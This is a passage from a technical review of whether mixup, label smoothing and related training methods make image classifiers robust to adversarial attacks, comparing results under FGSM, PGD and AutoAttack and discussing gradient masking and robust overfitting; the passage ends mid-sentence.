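With ten classes and $s = 0.1$, the best gap is about 4.5. At $s = 0.9$, the target is 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each other class, and the best gap is only 0.75. Fu and colleagues chose this extreme smoothing because it gave the highest accuracy under PGD. They trained a large network, a WideResNet, on CIFAR-10 and compared it with an adversarially trained network. Every attack in the table had an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255.

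| Attack | Accuracy with label smoothing | Accuracy with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD aimed at each wrong class in turn | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| APGD-CE, one of the attacks in AutoAttack | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD from starting points that vary the network's outputs | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD examples transferred from a standard network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

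The table shows that label smoothing's apparent robustness is an illusion. It beats adversarial training by more than 20 percentage points under ordinary PGD and adds almost no computation, but PGD with better starting points fooled the label-smoothing network on nearly every image. Adversarial examples made against a different network also did far more damage than ordinary PGD using the network's own gradients, which is a common sign of gradient masking. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was only about two percentage points lower under the strongest attack than under ordinary PGD.

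Another warning sign is that PGD became weaker when it took more, smaller steps. Accuracy was 64.01% under ten steps and 74.83% under twenty. Large steps apparently helped the attack escape places where the gradient pointed the wrong way. Fu and colleagues also found that their own variant of the attack worked better with larger steps against the label-smoothing network.

A likely explanation is that smoothing gives the score gap a best value and penalises gaps above or below it. The network then learns to keep the gap nearly constant around the training images. The gradient there is small, and its sign may reflect minor fluctuations instead of the direction of the boundary, even if the boundary is close. Fu and colleagues illustrate a related problem with a one-dimensional example, in which moving in the direction that lowers the correct class's score never reaches a boundary. They say they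 have not found the underlying reason smoothing changes the network in this way.

*Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately reproduces the problem by combining label smoothing with adversarial training on FGSM examples that start from larger random changes. The combination produced gradient masking and inflated robust accuracy, so soft labels can mislead researchers even when training includes adversarial examples.

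It is less clear how far this applies to mixup, because Fu and colleagues did not test mixup. According to Carratino and colleagues' analysis, mixup at $\alpha = 1$ softens labels on average as much as label smoothing with $s = 0.25$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, which Zhang and colleagues used for ResNet-101 in their accuracy tests, the equivalent $s$ is about 0.10. Fu and colleagues found a marked effect on PGD only when $s$ was above 0.3, which is more softening than mixup produces at its usual settings.

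With mixup, the softness of the label also depends on the image. An image that is 99% cat gets a label that is 99% cat, while label smoothing gives the same soft label to an image that is entirely cat. Mixup therefore does less to encourage a flat region around the training images, and it encourages the score to change steadily from one image to another.

The attacks by Zhang and colleagues fit this view. The mixup network had a 99.6% error under their white-box I-FGSM attack and 40.9% under the transferred version. This is the opposite of the result with heavy label smoothing, and it suggests that mixup does not hide useful gradients from a ten-step attack. Mixup could still have a milder effect that misleads only one-step attacks, which would explain why FGSM was so much less effective than I-FGSM against the mixup network.

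*Manifold Mixup* includes a check for gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had recommended. The check runs PGD for 200 steps of size 0.01 with no limit on the total change to the image. If the gradients are useful, this attack should eventually fool the network on every image. Accuracy fell to 1% for mixup and 0% for manifold mixup, which the paper takes as evidence that masking was not the main cause of its FGSM results.

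The check rules out gradients that are useless everywhere. But 200 steps of 0.01 can change a pixel by up to 2, twice the distance from black to white on a scale from 0 to 1. FGSM depends on the gradient at the original image, which could be misleading even if the gradients farther out are useful. The FGSM gains do not carry over to PGD, which is better evidence about what happens inside the radius.

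A direct test would train networks with each of mixup's two ingredients separately and attack them. Zhang and colleagues had already trained suitable networks to study ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 5.53% with ERM and 4.24% with mixup. Mixing the images but keeping a single hard label gave 5.17%, and label smoothing without mixing gave between 5.25% and 5.34%. Mixing the images and labels together therefore reduced the error much more than only mixing the images or only smoothing the labels. Zhang and colleagues did not report attacks on these networks, so their results do not show whether the same is true of the gain under FGSM.

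### Mixup with and without other augmentation

Zhang and colleagues added mixup to crops and flips in all their tests. *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues, 2024) reviews the earlier studies of mixup and similar methods and finds that all of them also combined the new method with older augmentations. The studies usually applied the new method to a fixed share of the training images as well. This made it hard to tell whether the new method, the older augmentations or the combination had affected robustness.

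They tested five augmentations separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-18:

- mixup with $\alpha = 1$
- manifold mixup with $\alpha = 2$
- CutMix
- Cutout, which blanks out a square of 16 by 16 pixels
- artificial images from a diffusion model, on CIFAR-10 only

They applied each method with ten probabilities, from 10% to 100%. They also combined each method with what they call classical augmentation, a random mixture of crops, flips, rotations and colour changes. For every setting, they trained the network three times and averaged the results.

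Their attack was PGD with 100 steps, each a fifth of the radius. The main results use an $L_2$ radius of 0.1 and an $L_\infty$ radius of 1/255, which they chose to be just large enough to reveal differences between the networks. Even attacks this small caused errors on roughly 50% to 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images, depending on how the network was trained. The table shows the direction of each effect compared with a network trained without augmentation.

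| Augmentation | Clean accuracy, used alone | Robustness, used alone | Robustness, with classical augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Slightly lower | Much lower | Higher |
| Manifold mixup | Much higher | Much lower | Higher |
| CutMix | Much higher | Much lower | Higher |
| Cutout | Slightly higher | Slightly lower | Much higher |
| Diffusion images | Much lower | About the same | Higher |
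| Classical augmentation | Much higher | Much higher | Not applicable |

Mixup alone made the network easier to attack, and robustness fell further as the share of mixed images rose. This dose effect means the drop is unlikely to be an accident of training. CutMix and manifold mixup had the same effect on robustness even though they improved clean accuracy, so the harm isn't simply the result of a worse classifier.

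When Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues added classical augmentation to mixup, the network became more robust than one trained without augmentation, but not as robust as one trained with classical augmentation alone. In a study that compared the combination only with no augmentation, mixup could therefore get credit for an improvement that came from the crops, flips and other changes.

The experiments with and without mixup differed in how often classical augmentation was applied. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues fixed its probability at 50% when they combined it with mixup, but raised it to as much as 100% when they used it alone. This could explain some of the difference in results, but probably not all of it, because they found that the probability had only a small effect on classical augmentation.

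Gradient masking is also unlikely to explain the main result, since masking in the mixup networks would have hidden their weakness. Masking could have produced this result only if it affected the networks without mixup more.

#### Roughness of the decision boundary

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues offered two further measurements to explain what mixup does. The first, decision-function roughness, uses random changes instead of an attack. Around each test image $x_i$, they draw $n$ random points $u_{ij}$ on the surface of a ball and count how often the predicted class changes. For $m$ test images, the roughness is

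$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) \ne f(u_{ij})\big],$$

where $f$ now stands for the predicted class and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 otherwise. They sample only the surface because, in high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to it.

Networks with rougher decision functions were more vulnerable to PGD. This agrees with Ford and colleagues' finding that errors under noise and errors under attack tend to go together. Mixup and CutMix alone gave rough decision functions, while classical augmentation gave smooth ones. In the main results on CIFAR-10, however, the roughness was only about 0.003 to 0.010. Even for the roughest network, a random change almost never altered the prediction, while PGD caused errors on most images. Roughness may therefore help to rank networks trained in similar ways, but it is a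 poor measure of how well any of them withstands an attack.

#### Distance to non-robust features

In their second measurement, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues tested whether augmented images resemble the useful but fragile patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues. They took 10,000 images from each of the two sets of replacement images that Ilyas and colleagues had built, one using an adversarially trained network and the other using a standard network. They added 10,000 augmented CIFAR-10 images and represented all the images by the activations of a separate, pretrained network, reduced to 100 dimensions. For each augmented image, they noted which of the two sets its nearest neighbour came from.

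| Augmentation | Other augmented images | Robust set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 27.47% | 19.71% | 52.82% |
| CutMix | 16.22% | 30.13% | 53.65% |
| Diffusion images | 43.43% | 17.73% | 38.84% |
| Cutout | 61.84% | 9.95% | 28.21% |
| Classical | 77.83% | 8.81% | 13.36% |
| Classical with mixup | 85.88% | 4.83% | 9.29% |
| Classical with CutMix | 70.09% | 14.20% | 15.71% |

About half of the mixup images were closest to an image in the non-robust set, compared with 13% of the images made by classical augmentation. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues suggest that such images carry spurious features, which could make the network more vulnerable.

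The figures support this only weakly. Mixup and CutMix images were also closer to the robust set than classically augmented images. The main difference may be that mixed images vary so much that they have few close neighbours among themselves, which leaves them nearer to both other sets. The measure also fails to predict robustness in one important case. Adding mixup to classical augmentation lowered the share of neighbours in the non-robust set from 13.36% to 9.29%, yet the resulting network was less robust than the one trained with classical augmentation alone.

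### How the results fit together

Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit from mixup, while Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found harm. Different baselines explain part of this apparent disagreement. Both networks in the white-box test by Zhang and colleagues were trained on crops and flips, so the test measures the effect of adding mixup to classical augmentation, not the effect of mixup alone. But Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that mixup lowered robustness in that comparison too.

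The number of attack steps explains most of the remaining disagreement between the studies. Zhang and colleagues found a large white-box benefit only under FGSM. Under their ten-step attack, there was no useful difference in top-1 error, and top-5 error favoured ERM. *Manifold Mixup* found the same contrast between FGSM and PGD on smaller images. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues used 100 steps throughout, so their results could not have shown a gain limited to one-step attacks.

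The ten-step attack by Zhang and colleagues showed neither a benefit nor much harm from mixup because its radius of 4/255 was large enough to break almost every image in both networks. When Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues raised their own radius to 4/255, every CIFAR-10 network had an error of about 98% or more. The differences between their networks were visible at 1/255. Attacks this small matter less in practice than attacks at 8/255, which researchers commonly use on CIFAR-10, but they can show whether mixup moves the decision boundary slightly.

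The effects of some differences between the studies remain untested. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues used small images and $\alpha = 1$, while Zhang and colleagues attacked networks trained on ImageNet, for which they recommend much weaker mixing. Neither group compared attacks on networks trained with different values of $\alpha$. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also used only PGD, without the other attacks in AutoAttack, so the robust accuracy of all their networks may be lower than they measured. They note that their results come only from images and may not carry over to other kinds of data.

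## Vicinal methods redesigned for robustness

Ordinary mixup generates its virtual examples independently of any attack, and multi-step attacks defeat the networks trained on them. Several groups have kept the vicinal form but changed where the virtual examples lie, how they are labeled, or how the network processes inputs at test time. Noisy mixup, for example, adds noise images to thicken the decision boundary. Other redesigns borrow more from adversarial training, which is also a vicinal method.

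### Adversarial training as a vicinal method

Let $r_i(f)$ be the permitted change to $x_i$ that raises the loss of network $f$ the most. Place the whole vicinity of example $i$ at that point and keep the label:

$$\nu_i^f = \text{a point mass at } \big(x_i + r_i(f),\; y_i\big).$$

The vicinal risk is then exactly the adversarial loss. Cheng, Chen and colleagues, in *Self-Progressing Robust Training*, make this connection, with the output of PGD in place of the true maximum. They describe ten training methods with a single loss,

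$$-\sum_k h(\tilde{y}_k) \ln g\big(f(\tilde{x})_k\big),$$

where $g$ adjusts the network's probabilities and $h$ adjusts the label. For ERM, mixup and adversarial training, $g$ and $h$ change nothing, so the three methods differ only in the virtual example $(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$.

The superscript $f$ indicates that the vicinity depends on the network. In the original method, Chapelle and colleagues chose the vicinities before training, as an estimate of $P$. An adversarial vicinity contains images that are not expected to occur naturally, and it changes with the weights, so the training program has to find it again at every update. Each PGD step takes another forward and backward pass through the network, so seven steps per image multiply the work by about eight. Cheng and colleagues measured a slightly larger increase on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training took 9.0 times as long as standard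 training for VGG-16 and 9.8 times as long for a Wide ResNet.

### Mixup Inference

Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, leave training alone. They start with a network trained with mixup and change how it classifies an input $x$:

1. Run the network on $x$ and note the predicted class.
2. Pick one of the other classes at random. (A second version always uses the predicted class.)
3. Draw a clean image $x_s$ of that class and form $\lambda x + (1-\lambda)x_s$, with a fixed $\lambda$.
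4. Run the network on the mixture. Repeat with new images and average the outputs.

Suppose an attacker has added $\delta$ to a clean image $x_0$. The mixture is then

$$\big(\lambda x_0 + (1-\lambda)x_s\big) + \lambda\delta.$$

Mixing scales the perturbation by $\lambda$ and places it on an image the attacker did not design it for. Pang and colleagues assume that mixup has made the network linear between clean images, so that the output for the mixture still contains a share $\lambda$ of the original class.

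Shrinking the perturbation is not enough on its own, because mixing shrinks the original image by the same factor. For example, with ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, suppose an attack has changed the network's prediction from "cat" with probability 1 to "dog" with probability 1. If the network is linear between clean images, the mixtures give "cat" an average probability of 0.5 from the original image and 0.056 from the random partners, none of which are dogs, and give "dog" nothing. If the halved perturbation then moves a probability $g$ from "cat" to "dog", the network predicts "cat" only if $0.556 - g > g$, so $g$ must be below 0.28. The full perturbation moved a probability of 1, so halving its effect would still leave the wrong answer, and the defence works only if the perturbation loses most of its effect on the mixed image.

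*VarMixup* (Mangla, Singh and colleagues, 2020) tested this defence on CIFAR-10 against PGD with a radius of 8/255. With ten PGD steps, the defence raised a mixup network's robust accuracy from 7.5% to 25.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.5% to 86.8%. With fifty steps, robust accuracy was only 11.3%. On SVHN, robust accuracy with the defence was 37.05% for a mixup network and 37.00% for an ERM network, so mixup training added almost nothing to robustness. It did help preserve clean accuracy, which was 90.0% for the mixup network and 71.9% for the ERM network.

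These ten- and fifty-step tests used oblivious attacks, which target the underlying network and ignore the mixing. An adaptive attack takes the whole defence into account. Pang and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks and argued that the random partners make them less effective. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed stronger adaptive attacks against thirteen published defences and circumvented all of them, including Mixup Inference. The gains measured with oblivious attacks are therefore poor evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

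Randomised smoothing also averages a network's answers over random versions of the input, but its robustness can be proved. The proof relies on the overlap between the Gaussian distributions around two nearby inputs. Mixing an input with a finite set of images produces isolated points, and even a slight change to the input moves all of them, so the network's answers at the old points guarantee nothing about its answers at the new ones.

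### VarMixup

Averaging the pixels of two photographs produces a double exposure, which looks unlike any real photograph. Mangla and colleagues mix compressed descriptions of the images instead:

1. Train a variational autoencoder on the training images. Its encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder turns a code back into an image.
2. Encode two training images and average their codes with a random weight $\lambda$.
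3. Decode the averaged code to get the virtual image, and average the labels with the same weight.
4. Train the classifier on these virtual examples.
5. At test time, mix the code of the input with codes of images from other classes, decode the results, and average the classifier's outputs over 30 such mixtures.

Mangla and colleagues expect mixup to work better along straight lines between codes than between pixels, because the autoencoder has "unfolded" the region that real images occupy. But in their own measurements, VarMixup's virtual images were further from the training images than ordinary mixup's, by two standard measures of similarity between sets of images. Mangla and colleagues then credit the robustness to these unusual images, which is almost the opposite explanation.

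The paper's main claim is that VarMixup beats adversarial training without training the classifier on adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy with and without the fifth step, under oblivious PGD with ten iterations and a radius of 8/255.

| Network | SVHN, clean | SVHN, PGD | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.47% | 0.45% | 49.96% | 0.0% |
| Mixup | 96.54% | 4.28% | 53.83% | 0.0% |
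| VarMixup | 96.72% | 2.59% | 46.98% | 0.01% |
| Mixup with Mixup Inference | 89.97% | 37.05% | 47.2% | 2.93% |
| VarMixup with latent mixing at test time | 88.45% | 78.08% | 42.88% | 12.75% |
| Adversarial training | 91.88% | 54.58% | 22.33% | 3.78% |

Training on the new vicinity barely improved robustness. Nearly all of the gain came from the test-time step, and it was measured against an attack that did not account for that step. The attack was also crude. Each of its ten steps was as large as the permitted radius, so each pixel could only take its original value or one of its two limits.

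Mangla and colleagues ran stronger tests on CIFAR-10. VarMixup with test-time mixing kept 65.1% accuracy under fifty oblivious PGD steps. Under SPSA, a gradient-free attack, it kept 76.3%, below the 79.7% of adversarial training. It did better than ordinary Mixup Inference in an adaptive test, but that test did not include adversarial training, so their claim that it beats adversarial training rests on oblivious attacks.

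The evidence for VarMixup is stronger on ordinary image corruptions such as blur and noise, where the evaluation used no test-time mixing. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 82.6% with VarMixup, compared with 74.7% with mixup and 69.3% with ERM. But a network trained on decoded images without mixing reached 79.7%, so the autoencoder accounts for most of the improvement over ERM.

### ALPS

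The loss on a virtual example depends on its label as well as its position, and the worst label is much easier to find than the worst position. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Regularization with Adversarial Labelling of Perturbed Samples*, base their method, ALPS, on this fact. It trains as follows:

1. Take a training image $x_i$ and move it part of the way towards a random second image. The weight on $x_i$ usually stays close to 1.
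2. Run the network on the moved image and find the class it considers least likely, $k^*$.
3. Start from the label of $x_i$, and move a share $\epsilon/2$ of it from the correct class to $k^*$.
4. Update the network on the moved image with this new label.

Unlike mixup, ALPS ignores the second image's label. The third step gives the label that maximizes the loss within an $L_1$ distance $\epsilon$ of the original. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so each unit of label moved from the correct class to class $k$ adds $\ln p_{\text{correct}} - \ln p_k$ to the loss. The increase is largest when $k$ is the class with the smallest probability. The step moves only $\epsilon/2$ because the $L_1$ distance counts both the amount taken from the correct class and the amount added to class $k$.

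For example, let $\epsilon = 0.4$, and let the network give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the least likely class 0.001. The ordinary loss is 0.11. With the adversarial label it is

$$-0.8 \ln 0.9 - 0.2 \ln 0.001 \approx 1.47.$$

The network can reduce this loss by raising the smallest probability, but another class then becomes the least likely. For a single image, the loss is lowest when the network gives the correct class probability $1 - \epsilon/2$ and divides the rest equally among the others. Label smoothing, an older method with no adversary, has exactly the same optimal prediction. ALPS therefore trains the network toward roughly the same target, although the two methods may behave differently during training.

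Guo and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 at a radius of 4/255, using ten steps for PGD. The table shows error rates, and the last column uses adversarial examples made against an ERM network.

| Training | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-10, transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 39.02% | 58.33% | 83.03% | 15.98% |
| Label smoothing | 27.38% | 42.78% | 79.65% | 13.80% |
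| Mixup | 31.96% | 71.02% | 88.80% | 12.78% |
| ALPS | 24.00% | 44.55% | 68.34% | 8.55% |

Mixup was more robust than ERM under FGSM but less robust under PGD, while ALPS was more robust than both under either attack. Plain label smoothing was slightly better than ALPS under PGD on CIFAR-10, which fits their shared target, but clearly worse on CIFAR-100. ALPS also had the lowest error on clean images, slightly below mixup's.

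The attack was probably too weak to support firm conclusions. It left the ERM network with 41.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas the 100-step attack by Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues reduced accuracy to about 2% or less at the same radius. Guo and colleagues also ran the check for gradient masking that *Manifold Mixup* had used, a 200-step attack with no limit on perturbation size, and accuracy fell to 0.22% or less. That check can still miss milder masking within the radius.

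### SPROUT

Cheng and colleagues combine three vicinities in a method called SPROUT. For each batch of training images, a program does the following:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every image.
2. Mix pairs of noisy images and their labels, as in mixup with $\alpha = 0.2$.
3. Soften each label by drawing it from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of probabilities that add up to 1. A vector $\beta$, with one entry per class, determines how the distribution spreads the label over the other classes.
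4. Change the network's weights to lower the loss, and change $\beta$ to raise it.

On CIFAR-10, the inner adversary therefore controls only ten numbers, shared by all the training images, while an attacker controls 3,072 values for each image separately. Cheng and colleagues chose the Dirichlet distribution because it can represent correlations between labels. But the loss is linear in the label, so the average loss depends only on the average label. Drawing labels at random adds noise to training without changing the objective for a given $\beta$.

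The paper doesn't make clear how much the labels soften. In the main formula, the distribution's parameters are 0.99 times the original label plus 0.01 times $\beta$. If all ten entries of $\beta$ equal 1, the correct class gets 92% of the average label. If the entries all grow to 10, it gets 55%. The printed algorithm sets no upper limit on the entries. It also swaps the two weights, which would make the labels much softer.

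In the reported results, a Wide ResNet trained with SPROUT correctly classified 66.2% of CIFAR-10 test images under 20 PGD steps at a radius of about 8/255, compared with 45.9% for adversarial training and 56.2% for TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack. With 200 steps, the figures were 64.3%, 45.0% and 56.0%. SPROUT also had the highest clean accuracy of the three, at 90.6%.

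Cheng and colleagues then removed parts of the method and attacked VGG-16 networks trained with what was left.

| Training | Accuracy, 20 PGD steps | Accuracy, 100 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.76% | 0.08% |
| Gaussian noise | 12.44% | 9.46% |
| Learned label smoothing | 29.64% | 9.77% |
| Mixup and learned smoothing | 17.53% | 7.97% |
| Noise and mixup | 41.88% | 40.29% |
| Noise and learned smoothing | 55.27% | 53.79% |
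| All three | 62.64% | 58.93% |
| Adversarial training | 36.63% | 36.29% |

Learned smoothing alone lost two thirds of its apparent robustness when the attack took more steps, as one would expect if it mainly made the gradients less useful. Cheng and colleagues write that SPROUT's accuracy is close to the sum of its three parts' separate accuracies. But that sum is 42.8% under 20 attack steps and 19.3% under 100, so the parts must interact strongly. The most surprising result is that noise and mixup together beat adversarial training, even though neither responds to the network or to an attacker.

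There is some evidence that SPROUT does more than mask gradients. Its networks correctly classified 86% to 89% of adversarial examples made against standard networks, compared with 8% for Fu and colleagues' label-smoothing network. But as in the tests of mixup with transferred examples, such examples can miss weaknesses specific to SPROUT. On ImageNet, SPROUT raised accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.01 from 9.1% to 52.9%, but the attack had to produce one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class.

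### Adversarial Vertex mixup

Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, put the attacker's search back into training. Their method, AVmixup, draws a line from each image through its adversarial example and trains on points along that line:

1. Run ten steps of PGD on the training image $x$ to find a perturbation $\delta$ within a radius of 8/255.
2. Go twice as far in the same direction, to $x + 2\delta$. This point is the adversarial vertex.
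3. Pick a random point on the segment between $x$ and the vertex, with every position equally likely.
4. Soften the label in proportion to the distance from $x$, and update the network.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the label at $x$ puts all its weight on the correct class, and the label at the vertex puts 10% on each of the ten classes. The ordinary adversarial example lies halfway between them, so its label gives the correct class 55% and each of the others 5%. AVmixup thus trains the network to become steadily less confident as an image moves in the attack direction, and to assign every class equal probability at twice the permitted radius.

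AVmixup is meant to reduce the overfitting that makes adversarially trained networks much more robust on their training images than on new ones. Lee and colleagues explain this overfitting with a version of the strong-and-weak-feature model of Tsipras and colleagues. In a small sample, some weak features look as reliable as the strong one by chance. Adversarial training relies on those and gives the other weak features no weight, although the best classifier for the true distribution would use them. AVmixup's softer labels are supposed to limit this effect. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the adversarially trained network's robustness on validation images began to fall about halfway through training, while the AVmixup network's kept rising.

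The table compares accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The CW attack is PGD with a loss based on the gap between the correct class's score and a wrong class's score.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with label smoothing | AVmixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.88% | 87.28% | 93.24% |
| FGSM | 62.68% | 66.09% | 78.25% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 47.69% | 53.49% | 62.67% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 46.34% | 50.87% | 58.23% |
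| CW, 20 steps | 47.35% | 50.60% | 53.63% |

AVmixup's lead over adversarial training shrinks from 15.6 percentage points under FGSM to 11.9 under 20 PGD steps and 6.3 under CW. Switching from PGD to CW, which uses a different loss, made the attack weaker against ordinary adversarial training but stronger against AVmixup, so part of the lead under PGD probably reflects how soft labels shape the cross-entropy gradient. Lee and colleagues warn that AVmixup may not withstand attacks unlike those used in training, but they rule out severe gradient masking because adversarial examples transferred from other networks did less damage than white-box attacks.

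Lee and colleagues also combined AVmixup with Feature Scatter, a form of adversarial training that perturbs a whole batch of images jointly. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under 20 PGD steps from 69.7% to 82.3%. The result depended heavily on the labels. Reducing the correct class's weight at the vertex from 0.7 to 0.3 lowered accuracy under the same attack to 57.7%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-100, the combined network was more accurate under FGSM (78.92%) than on clean images (78.62%), but its accuracy fell to 31.2% under 100 CW steps. Lee and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy under FGSM to training on points far out in the adversarial direction.

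### Training cost and AutoAttack

The cost of these methods depends on which part of the vicinity has to follow the network as it changes.

| Method | What adapts to the current network | Reported or expected training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Nothing | About the same as standard training |
| VarMixup | Nothing | 3 hours including the autoencoder, against 8.8 for adversarial training |
| ALPS | The label of each virtual example | About the same as mixup |
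| SPROUT | One vector that softens all the labels | 1.9 times standard training |
| AVmixup | The direction in which each image moves | About the same as adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | The position of each virtual example | 9 to 10 times standard training |

A formula gives the worst-case label, so adapting the labels takes little computation. There is no such formula for the worst-case image, because the network is not linear in its input, so the program has to search for it, which takes more computation. Attackers change images, however, so only the methods in the table that run this search train directly against attacks. Interpolated Adversarial Training, which mixes adversarial examples as well as clean ones, also needs this extra computation.

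If the results obtained with less computation held up, they would show that searching for adversarial images is unnecessary. But none of the main papers on VarMixup, ALPS, SPROUT and AVmixup reports a test with AutoAttack. This matters most for the three methods that soften labels more than mixup does, because Fu and colleagues' label-smoothing network looked robust under ordinary PGD but failed against one of AutoAttack's components. AVmixup's measured robustness would probably fall least in such a test, because AVmixup trains on points up to and beyond the attacker's limit, while ALPS and SPROUT train without searching for adversarial images.

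## Mixup and augmentation within adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the loss that the network minimises, but it still averages that loss over a fixed set of images. On CIFAR-10, PGD searches for the highest-loss point near each of the same 50,000 training images in every epoch. A network can learn to resist these attacks and still fail when a new image is attacked. Zhang and colleagues designed mixup to reduce this kind of dependence on individual training examples, so it could be more useful here than in standard training, which uses no adversarial examples.

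### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks throughout training. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end, although the adversarial loss on the training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. Standard training rarely has this problem, and engineers usually train for as long as their budget allows.

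The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. The table gives robust accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks.

| Dataset | Radius | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Wider networks showed the same decline, though their best versions were more robust. Rice and colleagues avoided the decline with early stopping. They set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the version of the network that scored highest. A ResNet-18 chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, almost as good as the 53.3% they got by choosing the version using those same test images.

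Early stopping also removed the apparent advantage of some newer methods. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, which many researchers took as a clear improvement on ordinary adversarial training. With the same architecture and attack, the best checkpoint from ordinary adversarial training reached 57.7%. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of its schedule, it overfitted too.

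They then tested whether other remedies for overfitting could do better, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tuning each method's strength.

| Remedy | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup, $\alpha = 1.4$ | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images, labelled by a standard classifier | 59.8% | 52.9% |

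Mixup kept the decline to 2.8 percentage points, but its best version was only 0.4 points ahead of early stopping, and its final version was behind. Rice and colleagues found that mixup and Cutout were either too weak to prevent overfitting or so strong that the network fit the data poorly. Only the extra images clearly raised the best result. Robust accuracy with those images varied a lot from one pass to the next, so the average at the end was much lower than the best.

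The benefit of extra images suggests that a shortage of data causes much of the problem. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, report that robust overfitting disappeared when they added 500,000 images of this kind. This agrees with the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which robust classification needs far more examples than ordinary classification. A shortage of data seems to explain much of why adversarially trained networks are not more robust, though it explains little about why standard networks are fragile.

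### Interpolated Adversarial Training

Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, had a different aim. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, and they wanted to recover some of it without losing robustness. For each batch, their method works as follows:

1. Mix pairs of clean images and their labels, as in mixup, and compute the loss.
2. Run seven steps of PGD on each original image, within an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255.
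3. Mix pairs of the resulting adversarial images, along with the labels of the original images, and compute the loss.
4. Average the two losses and update the network.

A second version uses manifold mixup in the first and third steps. The attack comes before the mixing, so the extra computation is small compared with PGD. Adversarial Vertex mixup instead mixes each image with a point further along its own adversarial direction.

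The table shows accuracies calculated from the error rates that Lamb and colleagues report. The network is a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and all attacks have a radius of 8/255. For a fair comparison, their ordinary adversarial training also uses both clean and adversarial images.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.57% | 43.08% | 0.17% | 0.00% |
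| Mixup | 96.75% | 67.37% | 7.25% | 0.73% |
| Adversarial training | 87.68% | 58.13% | 49.03% | 45.13% |
| Adversarial training with mixup | 93.55% | 66.17% | 50.12% | 45.11% |
| Adversarial training with manifold mixup | 93.52% | 64.82% | 49.92% | 44.82% |

Mixup recovered almost six of the eight points of clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, while robust accuracy under 20 PGD steps stayed the same. The PGD examples therefore provided essentially all the robustness.

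The result was less favourable on SVHN, where adding mixup lowered a Wide ResNet's robust accuracy under 20 PGD steps from 46.5% to 41.6%. Under seven steps, the number used in training, mixup raised accuracy slightly. Manifold mixup reached 47.2% under 20 steps.

Tests at other radii show what mixing costs. Lamb and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 PGD steps.

| Attack radius | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with mixup |
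|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.9% | 89.9% |
| 1/255 | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| 2/255 | 71.5% | 74.4% |
| 5/255 | 56.3% | 55.0% |
| 8/255 | 39.0% | 38.4% |
| 10/255 | 25.3% | 21.5% |

The mixup network is more accurate under weak attacks and less accurate under strong ones. At a radius of 5/255, the result also depends on the number of attack steps. The mixup network is 1.1 points more accurate under five steps but 1.7 points less accurate under 1,000.

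The order of the steps may explain this pattern. Let $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ be the changes that PGD finds for two images. The mixed adversarial image is

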